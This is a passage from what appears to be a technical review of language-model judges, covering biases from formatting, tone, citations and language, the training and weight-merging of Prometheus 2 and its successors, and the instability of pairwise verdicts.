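Later studies confirm that irrelevant features still affect pairwise verdicts, but the features that matter have changed. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges could declare a tie, which was the right verdict. Four of them instead favoured markdown, choosing it more often than plain prose by 40 to 76 percentage points. For the fifth, GPT-4o, the difference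 was 10 points. Formatting can make a text easier to read, but the four judges favoured it more than people did. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose markdown 73–97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

Citations can have a similar effect. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and similar markings to one of two answers with the same content. GPT-5.5 chose the marked answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%, although all three could declare a tie. Source labels had a much stronger effect than extra text alone, so length was not the main cause.

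The broadest test of recent judges is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026). They took pairs with a known better response, changed one irrelevant thing at a time and counted how many verdicts changed. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rewriting a response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone changed 29 to 38 more verdicts per 100 than showing the judge the same prompt twice.

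That is close to the 35% in the older study, but in the opposite direction, because the newer judges marked down responses with the emotional tone. The tone lowered a response's share of the verdicts by 55 to 77 points when the better response had it and by 1 to 4 points when the worse one did, so a weak model could not have gained by using it. Padding the worse response with redundant text changed at most 3 verdicts per 100, compared with 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found almost no preference for length among 21 judges on MT-Bench, though with only one rubric.

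These judges also switched away from responses with citations, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. But the citations in this test were invented, and some were absurd, such as one that attributed a remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela, so distrusting them may be good judgment. An angry rewrite of a maths solution may also be less clear, so some of the 29 to 38 changes may not be errors.

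Tripathi and colleagues' claim that an assertive tone helps weak models therefore needs a new test before it can be applied to current judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested emotional tones but not a merely confident one. All four studies measured bias only in pairwise verdicts, so they don't show whether the same judges would resist the distractors better when scoring one response at a time.

### The language of the answer

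The language of a response should often be irrelevant too. If the criterion is accuracy, a correct explanation of why the sky is blue is equally good in English and in Swahili. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* with MMMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects that professionals translated from English into 14 other languages. They removed questions whose options contained only formulas or other text common to all languages, which left 11,478 questions in each of the 15 languages.

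Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and both general and specialised open models, compared a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. They were prompted to ignore the language and reply only "1" or "2", which ruled out ties and explanations. The results are averages over both answer orders, except for GPT-5.1, which ran in one order to save money.

In the mixed-language test, one answer was in English and the other in, say, Swahili. The researchers varied which of the two was correct and which language the question was in. They measured the preference for English as

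accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct.

A hypothetical judge that is right 85% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 65% of the time when it is in Swahili has a 20-point preference for English. A judge that ignored language would have a preference of zero, even if it were weak at the subject.

Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When it was in another language, Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model, still favoured English answers for almost every language, while M-Prometheus 14B, a multilingual judge, almost always favoured answers in the language of the question.

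One possible cause is that judges favour familiar text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so familiar text has low perplexity. M-Prometheus did tend to prefer answers with lower perplexity, but the correlation was modest, at about −0.3 to −0.4. Language still made a difference between answers of equal perplexity, and this effect was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

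Here one answer was right and the other wrong, so an irrelevant feature reduced accuracy even where the judge had a real difference to find. But this doesn't favour absolute scoring, because earlier studies cited by Zhou and colleagues found that judges also give lower scores to single responses in less common languages. A judge can tell that an answer is in Yoruba without seeing an English one beside it. Scoring responses alone should help most with features that stand out only by contrast, such as a slightly more confident tone.

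### When a tie hides a real difference

Those who favour comparison reply that a tie isn't always the right answer, because a coarse scale that hides trivial differences between responses can also hide important ones.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs of responses that were similar in quality, but the stored quality ratings were equal in only 16.1%. Most of the pairs it tied therefore differed in rated quality. When GPT-5 compared responses directly, its accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs with a small quality gap to 94.1% on pairs with a large one. Accuracy would not have followed the quality gap so closely if distractors had decided most verdicts.

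Scores can fail to show an effect across a whole experiment. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it emphasize chosen values more. The adjusted responses won 55–65% of pairwise comparisons, but the strength of the adjustment explained less than 3% of the variation in scores from 0 to 10.

Showing a judge a second response can make its scores more accurate. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like responses sound in 47 languages, judges scored responses using a detailed rubric. Their accuracy in choosing the better of two responses was up to 18 points higher when they saw both together than when they saw one at a time. Adding examples of scored responses to the prompt helped much less.

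Comparison isn't always better than scoring each response alone. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparison's advantage on academic papers came from where the scores fell on the scale, and that it disappeared after recalibration. The scores had ranked the papers about as well as comparison did. Comparison can also produce false ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), four judges comparing search results called an unacceptable passage equal to the best one in nearly a third of cases.

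Zhao and colleagues tested both sides of this problem with the same judges. Alongside the pairs with identical content, they built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with the citation markings left out a necessary step. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs, so calling a tie in those 91 was a mistake. In another 100 pairs, the gap was so slight that both annotators preferred the plainer answer in only one, so a tie was a reasonable way to express doubt.

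They then told the judges, in increasingly strict terms, to ignore citations. Under the strictest prompt, the worse answer with citations never won, and the judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time. But on pairs where one answer lacked a step, they began to declare ties where people saw a clear winner, even under some of the milder prompts. Removing the citation styling worked better than telling the judges to ignore it. When one call rewrote both answers without the styling and a second compared the rewritten versions, the judges chose the complete answer in 96.5–100% of cases.

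## The case for a stated criterion, a reference and a written comparison

Kim and colleagues argue that a language-model judge should have a criterion chosen by the user and a reference answer, and should write out its reasons before it decides, whether it scores one response or compares two. They are more concerned with these requirements than with how many responses a judge should see at once, which is the subject of the dispute over protocols. They built Prometheus 2, an open judge, on this plan.

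A stated criterion defines what "better" means, so the judge doesn't have to choose between exactness and ease of reading on the user's behalf. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the judge's first version, gives readability for children, playful humour and cultural sensitivity as examples of custom criteria.

With a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to solve the task itself. If the judge lacks the fact that violet light scatters more than blue, the reference can supply it. The reference can also mislead, if the judge marks down a good response for taking a different approach. Written feedback lets the judge work through the differences before it gives a verdict, and lets the user check the grounds for that verdict.

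There were also practical reasons to build an open judge. In 2023, a user who wanted a judge to follow such criteria had little choice but to use GPT-4, because even the largest open model Kim and colleagues tried was not good enough. But OpenAI could change GPT-4 without notice, which made results hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues also estimated that using it to grade 16 models on 1,000 instances could cost over $2,000.

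### From two responses to feedback and a verdict

For pairwise comparison, Prometheus 2 implements the mapping

(instruction, response A, response B, reference answer, criterion) → (feedback, verdict).

For absolute scoring, it takes one response and a full score rubric, and returns feedback and a whole number from 1 to 5.

The order of the feedback and the verdict matters because a language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on the text before it. The verdict can draw on the feedback if the feedback comes first, whereas feedback written afterwards could only justify a verdict already given.

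The prompt casts the model as a fair judge who compares performances. The model must write detailed feedback on both responses, based strictly on the criterion and not on general quality, and then choose the better one. The output must consist of the feedback, a fixed marker and the letter A or B, so that a program can find the verdict.

For the running example, the fields of the prompt would be:

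- Instruction: Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue.
- Response A: the wavelength explanation.
- Response B: the rainbow explanation.
- Reference answer: "White sunlight is a mix of colours. Air scatters blue light much more than red, so blue comes at you from all over the sky. Violet scatters even more, but sunlight contains less of it and our eyes are less sensitive to it."
- Criterion: Is the explanation suitable for a ten-year-old?

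(The published template for comparisons has no field for the reference answer. It stands here where the team placed it when they produced the training data.)

The feedback, followed by a verdict of B, might then read: "Both responses explain that sunlight is a mixture and that air spreads blue light around. Response A describes this with wavelengths, molecules and nanometres, which few ten-year-olds know. Response B uses a rainbow and the idea of bouncing, which they can picture. Response B is therefore more suitable."

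If the user changes only the last field, to accuracy, the feedback should change too and lead to a verdict of A: "Both responses give the right basic cause. Response A adds the rule that short wavelengths scatter more, and by how much. Response B wrongly says that blue bounces around the most, when violet does. Response A is therefore more accurate." Neither response mentions violet, so the judge would have to know that violet scatters most, work it out from response A's rule or take it from the reference.

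Both texts begin with what the responses share. That narrows the question, since a point that both responses make can't favour either of them.

### Turning scores into 200,000 comparisons

To train a judge on this mapping, the team needed examples of all its parts, and existing collections of human preferences had neither criteria nor written comparisons. They started from the Feedback Collection, which Kim and colleagues had produced for the first Prometheus in 2023, almost entirely with GPT-4:

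- The researchers wrote 50 score rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded them to 1,000.
- GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, which makes 20,000.
- For each instruction, it wrote five responses, one to earn each score from 1 to 5, and feedback to justify each score.
- It also wrote a second response worth 5, which became the reference answer.

Each score is therefore a target that GPT-4 wrote the response to meet, and nobody graded the finished responses. The researchers aimed for an equal number of responses at each score, and for similar lengths across scores so that the judge would not learn to reward length.

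The Preference Collection, which Kim and colleagues made for Prometheus 2, turns these responses into pairs. The five responses to each instruction form 10 pairs, so 20,000 instructions give 200,000 pairs. In each pair, the response with the higher score wins. A and B each win 100,000 times, which removes one way for the judge to learn a position bias. Of the ten pairs, four differ by only one point, three by two, two by three, and one by four.

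The old feedback discussed one response at a time, so GPT-4 wrote new feedback for every pair. GPT-4 was told which response had won and had to explain why it was better. It had to begin with the responses' similarities and differences, and name the winner only at the end. It could use the reference answer but not mention it. Human annotators checked a sample of this feedback and found that nearly all of it fitted the verdict and the criterion.

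### What such examples can teach

GPT-4 started from the verdict and wrote feedback to justify it, although the feedback reads like reasoning that leads to the verdict. Prometheus 2 has to write the same kind of feedback without being given the verdict.

A little probability shows what this could mean. Let x be the prompt and v a piece of feedback. A judge that imitated the training data perfectly would write v with probability

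P(v | x) = P(A | x) × P(v | x, A) + P(B | x) × P(v | x, B).

Here P(A | x) is the probability that A is the winner, given the prompt, and P(v | x, A) is the probability that GPT-4 would write v if told that A had won. If P(A | x) is 0.7, the judge writes a case for A 70% of the time and for B 30% of the time. The letter at the end adds almost no information, because in nearly every training text the feedback supports the named winner. In effect, the judge picks a winner at the first sentence that favours one response, and the rest of the feedback supports that choice.

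Real judges don't imitate perfectly, so the feedback may still improve the verdict. Because GPT-4 had to withhold the winner's name, many of its texts probably list several differences before favoring one response, and a judge that writes such a list has more to base its verdict on. But GPT-4's prompt gave it no reason to write feedback that corrects a first impression, so a judge trained on these texts gets little practice in revising an initial judgment.

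The method also doesn't check the labels. Suppose the response GPT-4 wrote for a target score of 3 is as good as the one it wrote for a 4. The feedback would still favor the response with the higher target, and the judge would learn from a bad argument. If GPT-4 had judged the pair without knowing the winner, a disagreement with the label could have exposed the mistake.

The training data also never includes the same pair under two criteria with opposite winners, because each instruction belongs to one rubric. GPT-4 wrote the weaker response to fail on the stated criterion, but such a response may often look worse in general, so the judge could get many training pairs right without using the criterion. The two explanations of the blue sky, judged once for accuracy and once for suitability, would be better training examples because no fixed idea of quality gives the right verdict both times.

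### Merging two judges into one

Kim and colleagues started from two general open models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They trained one copy of each on the 100,000 scored responses and another on the 200,000 pairs. Then they merged the two copies of each model.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and these models have billions of them. The simplest merge averages the copies weight by weight:

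θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p.

θ_d stands for the weights of the copy trained to score, θ_p for those of the copy trained to compare, and α for the share of the first. If a weight is 0.30 in the scoring copy and 0.50 in the pairwise copy, α = 0.5 gives 0.40. Averaging two unrelated models this way would produce nonsense, but these two began as the same model, so a given weight presumably still does a similar job in both.

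The team used a variant called DARE-Linear for the final judges. It drops a random share of the changes that training made to the weights, scales up the rest to compensate and combines what remains.

The obvious alternative is joint training, where one copy is trained on both kinds of data. The table compares these options. For comparing, it gives average accuracy, in percent, on the three human-labelled sets from the format test (HHH Alignment, MT-Bench and Auto-J Eval). For scoring, it gives average correlations with GPT-4's scores on three other benchmarks.

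| Training | Comparing, 7B | Comparing, 8x7B | Scoring, 7B | Scoring, 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 64.06 | 74.56 | 0.417 | 0.541 |
| Scores only | 64.82 | 64.40 | 0.539 | 0.625 |
| Pairs only | 72.61 | 75.36 | – | – |
| Both, jointly | 73.06 | 75.29 | 0.485 | 0.595 |
| Both, merged | 73.50 | 79.15 | 0.624 | 0.670 |

(Two of the paper's averages look slightly off. The untrained 8x7B model's three results average 74.1, and the merged 7B judge's 0.624 seems to include a score that belongs to the 8x7B judge. Neither affects the pattern.)

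With Mixtral as the base, training on pairs alone or on both kinds of data jointly added less than a point to pairwise accuracy, while merging added 4.6 points. The gain from merging was uneven across benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 77.4% to 85.5% on HHH Alignment and from 73.5% to 80.0% on Auto-J Eval, but only from 71.4% to 72.0% on MT-Bench.

On the 7B model, most of the improvement came from the pairwise data, which added 8.6 points. Merging added another 0.9 points and was only 0.4 points ahead of joint training. Merging lowered accuracy on HHH Alignment by 4 points, or 9 of the 221 pairs, but raised it on the other two sets.

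The 0.4-point lead is too small to mean much. The six merging methods the team tried on the 7B copies had average accuracies from 72.4% to 74.2% on the three sets, and joint training fell in the middle of that range at 73.1%. The team also chose DARE-Linear by its results on the benchmarks they report, which slightly favours merging. The scoring results are stronger evidence for merging at this size, because joint training did worse than training on scores alone, and merging did clearly better than both.

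### Is it just the benefit of averaging?

Averaging several models often helps because their individual errors partly cancel. To test whether this explained the benefit of merging, Kim and colleagues trained pairs of 7B judges on the same data with different random seeds and merged each pair. If averaging alone were responsible, these merges should have helped too.

Merging two judges of the same type did not improve on a single judge. Two merged pairwise judges reached 72.21%, against 72.61% for one, and two merged scoring judges had an average correlation of 0.517, against 0.539 for one. Only merging a scoring judge with a pairwise judge did better than the single judges, with 73.50% and an average correlation of 0.624.

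This is good evidence for scoring but weaker evidence for comparison, because the gain at 7B is so small and the team did not repeat the test on Mixtral, where merging had made a real difference.

When they varied α, the judge scored best at 0.5 and compared best at 0.3, which puts 70% of the weight on the pairwise copy. Learning to compare improved the judge's scoring more than learning to score improved its comparisons. They tentatively suggest that the two tasks are similar enough to share weights but too different to learn well together.

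This result suggests that a developer who wants a better scoring judge should also train it to compare, so it doesn't clearly favor either side of the dispute over protocols. It is much weaker evidence for the third view. Every training example in the table had a criterion, a reference answer and written feedback, so the comparison can't show what any of the three contributes. Kim and colleagues did test the reference answer separately, and found that judges' scores agreed better with people's when the judges had one.

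### What Preference Bench measures

Prometheus 2 was built to judge by custom criteria, so the most important test for it is one with many criteria. Preference Bench has 2,000 pairs, covering 200 criteria and 200 instructions. The 7B model judges 93.25% of the pairs correctly, compared with 89.85% for Claude 3 Opus and 85.50% for GPT-4-1106.

But the team made Preference Bench in the same way as the training data. The labels come from the target scores GPT-4 used when writing the responses, so a judge does well if it can identify which of two GPT-4 responses had the higher target. Prometheus 2 was trained on 200,000 examples of this task. On the three sets with human labels, the 7B version of Prometheus 2 trails GPT-4-1106 by 8 to 16 points.

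Those three sets hardly test custom criteria. They have six criteria in total, four in HHH Alignment and one in each of the others. None of the sets comes with reference answers. So the 2024 paper has no test of the full mapping against human judgments, in which the judge is given two responses, a custom criterion and a reference answer, and its choice is compared with a person's.

Kim and colleagues list further limits. The judge can only give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between A and B. A user who wants a scale to 10, a checklist or a ranking of five responses would need another model, because an open judge trained in one or two formats tends to lose the ability to work in others. The Preference Collection is entirely in English.

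### What later judges changed

Successors have kept the criterion in the prompt and the feedback before the verdict. The biggest change is in where the feedback comes from.

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, 20,000 examples with their rubrics but without the right answers. The model had to reason its way to a verdict, and the researchers kept its text only if the verdict was correct, which left about 14,000 examples. In these, the reasoning came before the verdict. The method's weakness is that a wrong argument can still lead to the correct verdict, which happens easily when there are only two options.

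Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, train their judge, FARE, without a teacher. FARE makes four attempts at each training example, and they train it on one that reached the right verdict. If all four fail, they drop the example. This takes little enough compute that they could use 2.5 million examples, about a third of them pairs.

The most elaborate answer to the problem of reasons made to fit comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*. Their judge works in four steps:

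1. It lists the differences between the two responses, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the instruction asks for them.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and names a winner.

The teacher model that wrote the training examples was never told which response won, and in the second step it was given only the instruction and the list of differences. If it had also been given the responses, it might have written criteria to suit the one it already preferred. In the sky example, the list might say that one response uses units and technical terms while the other uses everyday words. A natural criterion for this instruction would be that a ten-year-old should know the vocabulary.

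Chen and colleagues then trained the judge further by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. The reward was

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (match with the teacher's evidence).

The full training reward gives little for a right verdict with the wrong reasons and nothing for a wrong verdict. When training rewarded verdicts only for being right, the share that were right without matching evidence, meaning evidence that agreed with what the teacher model had written, rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. With the full reward, it fell to 5.1%. These shares measure closeness to the teacher, but accuracy on RM-Bench, a test built to catch judges that follow style instead of content, doesn't depend on the teacher's opinion. It was 71.8% with the simple reward and 76.1% with the full one.

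In *RightDiff*, the judge works out the criteria from the pair of responses, whereas Prometheus 2 takes a criterion from the user. *CDRRM* (2026) also generates its criteria, using one model to write them and another to apply them in a written justification before it chooses. Generated criteria are convenient for someone who wants to know which response people would generally prefer, but they are less useful to a teacher who cares only about suitability for a ten-year-old and doesn't want the judge to decide that accuracy matters more.

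R3 lets the user supply any rubric at the time of use. It can give scores, compare pairs and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary is faithful. *mR3* (2025) extends the approach to 72 languages and reports that its models outperform gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model up to nine times their size.

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added training data in five more languages, this time written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They supplied a reference answer for only half of the new instructions, so that the judge would learn to work with and without one. They also used five pairs of responses per instruction instead of ten. The response scored 5 is paired with each of the other four, and the response scored 4 is paired with the one scored 2, so only one of the five pairs differs by a single point. This probably makes the labels more reliable, but it gives the judge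 fewer close comparisons to learn from.

Xu and colleagues avoid having the judge write its own reference answer when none is available. A wrong reference can badly damage the verdict, and writing a correct answer is usually harder than recognising one.

### Does training with a rubric help?

Anugraha and colleagues come closer than the 2024 paper to testing the separate parts of the third view, because they trained the same 14B model with parts of the data removed. The model trained on the full data scored 83.5% on RM-Bench. It scored 76.3% without rubrics and 71.2% without the reasoning text. Removing only the short explanation after the reasoning barely changed the score, which was 83.1%.

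This supports the criterion and the written reasoning less strongly than it first appears. The untrained base model gets 81.5% on the same test, and the full recipe added 2 points to that. The versions trained without rubrics or reasoning scored below the base model, so much of the gap reflects the harm done by poorer training data.

The rubrics for pairs were also fairly generic. The team generated them from a few templates and varied the wording, so the result doesn't show that the judge can follow an unusual criterion when it conflicts with the judge's default standard of quality.

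### Where these judges now stand

The 2024 scores are outdated. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, Pombal and colleagues measured 74.1% for Prometheus 2 8x7B and 82.4% for Qwen2.5-14B, a general model with no special training as a judge. The base models explain part of the difference. When Pombal and colleagues trained several base models on the same data, Mistral 7B reached 70.8% and Qwen2.5-7B reached 77.7%.

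Prometheus 2 still leads on its own benchmark, Feedback Bench, the scoring counterpart of Preference Bench. In tests by Anugraha and colleagues, the 7B judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the target scores, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the R3 judges and 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. On RewardBench, however, the same 7B judge gets 71.6% and GPT-5 mini gets 91.8%.

Comparing each judge with its own base model is a fairer way to measure the effect of special training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

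| Judge | Test | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Mistral 7B | three human-labelled sets | 64.1 | 73.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, Mixtral 8x7B | three human-labelled sets | 74.6 | 79.2 |
| Pombal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | RewardBench | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| Anugraha and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 74.1 | 85.2 |
| Anugraha and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | 88.7 | 89.6 |
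| Xu and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 |

When one team trained both a weaker and a stronger model, the weaker one gained more. The 14B judge by Pombal and colleagues even lost accuracy in English, though it improved at multilingual judging, which it was built for. On MM-Eval, a set of pairs in up to 18 languages, it scored 77.3%, against 68.2% for its base model and 71.9% for GPT-4o.

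The strongest general models are well ahead of all of these judges. In 2025, Xu and colleagues measured 84.9% accuracy for GPT-5 on JudgeBench, against 64.3% for their own best judge, counting inconsistent verdicts as errors. An open judge still has the advantages that motivated the first Prometheus, above all a fixed version that its user controls. But the criterion, the reference and the request for a written comparison are only text in a prompt, so anyone can give them to a general model.

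It is harder to say which open judge is best. Chen and colleagues report that their 8B judge averages 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, more than any other open judge in their comparison. They left out R3, whose judge on the same Qwen3-8B base averages 85.1% in its own paper. But scores from different papers are hard to compare. The 8B version of FARE scores 79.2% on RM-Bench in Xu and colleagues' paper and 70.5% in Chen and colleagues' paper.

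Prometheus 2 has held up worst on tasks that hardly existed when the team built it. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had judges score the steps that an AI agent takes when it calls other software. Prometheus 2 agreed with a program's scores 57–69% of the time, on a measure where an uninformed judge would get about 50%, and scored 20 to 30 points lower than six general-purpose judges. The test used absolute scoring, and the judge had to mark four qualities at once as 0, ½ or 1, a format it had never seen in training. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the loss of flexibility that Kim and colleagues warned about, rather than from poor judgment of the agent's work.

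## How stable are pairwise verdicts, and does instability matter?

A judge that picks one response today may pick the other tomorrow. Suppose it has said that the rainbow explanation of the blue sky suits a ten-year-old better than the wavelength explanation. That verdict can turn out to be unstable in four ways:

- Random change: the judge gets exactly the same prompt again and picks the wavelength explanation.
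- Position bias: the judge picks the wavelength explanation once the two responses swap places.
- Broken transitivity: the judge prefers the rainbow explanation to the wavelength one and the wavelength one to response C (the sky reflects the sea), but prefers C to the rainbow explanation.
- Disagreement between formats: the judge prefers the rainbow explanation side by side, but gives the wavelength explanation the higher score when it sees each alone.

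These need different remedies. For example, asking the judge again helps with random change but not with position bias. Many studies report a single number that mixes two or more of them.

### The same question, fifty times

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. In each pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote one response and the stronger GPT-4o wrote the other. This was a stress test because the responses were good and close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

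The flip rate of a question is the share of trials that went against the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (trials with the most common verdict) / (all trials).

If 43 of 50 trials favour response A, the flip rate is 14%. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across both judges but varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on 8 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. Each judge also had a flip rate above 20% on 8 questions. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict came up in only 22 of 50 trials, which is less than half because the judge could also declare a tie.

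The chance that a second run contradicts the first is higher than the flip rate. If 86% of runs favour A and 14% favour B, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses across trials, so the flip rate combines chance with position effects. A deterministic judge that always chose whichever response came first would split its votes between the two and have a flip rate of about 45%.

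A further test at temperature 0, where a model chooses its most probable output, helps separate chance from position effects. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. If the order was still shuffled in this test, any strong position effect should have remained. Chance would then explain most of GPT-4o-mini's flips, while position could explain more than half of GPT-4.1-mini's.

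The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of the 29 questions. But the paper uses "A" both for the response in the first slot and for the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The second meaning fits the results better. A judge could choose the same slot in all 50 shuffled trials only by ignoring the text completely, which GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to have done on 8 questions. The 21 wins may therefore reflect GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own writing, which Yagubyan mentions as a possible cause.

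*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often verdicts change by chance alone. Four judges compared responses from ten models with a fixed baseline response, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0 with the responses in the same order. Two runs of the same comparison disagreed between 0.13% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 9.7% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5), with a rate of about 5% for the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini never changed its verdict on about 87% of the comparisons, but on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects that the cause is small rounding differences in how cloud servers process batches of requests, but did not test this.

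Switching to absolute scoring does not eliminate random change, because scores also change between runs. The same judges scored single MT-Bench responses from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari checked which of two models had the higher score on each first-turn question. The result (first model, second model or neither) changed between runs in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single score typically differed by about 0.6 points from the judge's average for that response, which is more than the average gap between the two responses.

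### What voting fixes

The usual remedy for random changes in a verdict is to run the judge several times and take the majority. If a judge picks A in 80% of runs, the majority is A 90% of the time with 3 runs and 99% of the time with 11. If it picks A in only 60% of runs, the majority is A 75% of the time with 11 runs, and with 51 runs it is still B about 7% of the time.

The 29 questions followed this pattern. A single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Yagubyan found that, on average, it took 3 votes to match that majority with 90% probability and 11 votes to match it with 95%. On the 14 steadiest questions, 3 votes were enough for 95%. On the other 15, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 votes were not enough for 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority, which may be due to chance on a question that splits 26 to 24.

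Voting can't fix an error that every vote shares, and it can make the error more frequent. Suppose B is the better response, but the judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first. The majority of eleven votes in that order will favor A 99% of the time.

Some real judges combine steady verdicts with strong position bias. *Reliability without Validity* ran 17 judges three to five times on each pair, in both orders and at temperature 0. The table shows how well each judge agreed with itself across repeated runs on MT-Bench (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and how often its verdict changed when the responses were swapped.

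| Judge | Agreement with itself | Changed with order, MT-Bench | Changed with order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, so a developer who checked only repeatability would have rated it the best. But it was also the most sensitive to the order of the two answers. The two strongest judges rarely changed their verdicts when the order changed, even with their extended reasoning switched off or limited.

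If order-dependent verdicts were due to chance, they should favour each slot about equally often. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted them for three judges of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second 273 times and the first 27 times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer such pairs, and its choices were more even, at 68 to 38.

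Which position a judge favours can also depend on the task. Brocai and Becker found that when GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on school texts but only 3% of the time on student essays. A developer therefore can't measure the bias on one task and apply the same correction to every other task.

Splitting the votes equally between the two orders cancels a constant preference for one slot, but not a preference for markdown or a cheerful tone, because these features move with the response. It also doesn't measure how much the verdict depends on the prompt or the choice of judge. When Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts also differed on 7 of the 29 questions.

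Allowing ties also affects the measured instability. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick a winner for 1,200 pairs, each shown in both orders. They chose the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% to 53% of pairs. Random choice would do so in 50%. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict on 30 of 100 pairs. Given an "equal" option, it might call a tie in both orders on 20 of those pairs and in one order on the other 10. Reversals would then fall from 30 to 0, but the judge would still name a consistent winner on only 70 pairs.

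### Six answers to each question

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, which tests whether a judge's verdicts on a set of answers are consistent with one another. Because it checks only consistency, SAGE needs no human labels. Each of its 650 questions has six answers, and the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question.

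The test has an easy version and a hard version. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, as when a developer picks the best of several drafts from one model.

Feng and colleagues use two measures:

- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of the 15 pairs on which the verdicts in the two orders conflict. A tie in one order and a winner in the other counts as a conflict.
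- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

A judge that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in both presentation orders would have an IPI of 0, because its two verdicts on each pair agree. Its TOV would be 2, because removing the cycle by reversing its preference between C and A means changing two verdicts, one for each order.

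The table gives the IPI for four of the 13 general models in the test and for human annotators. The last two columns show how often a judge's comparisons agreed with its own scores.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | Agreement with own scores, easy | Agreement with own scores, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 77.7% | 41.5% |
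| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | – | – |

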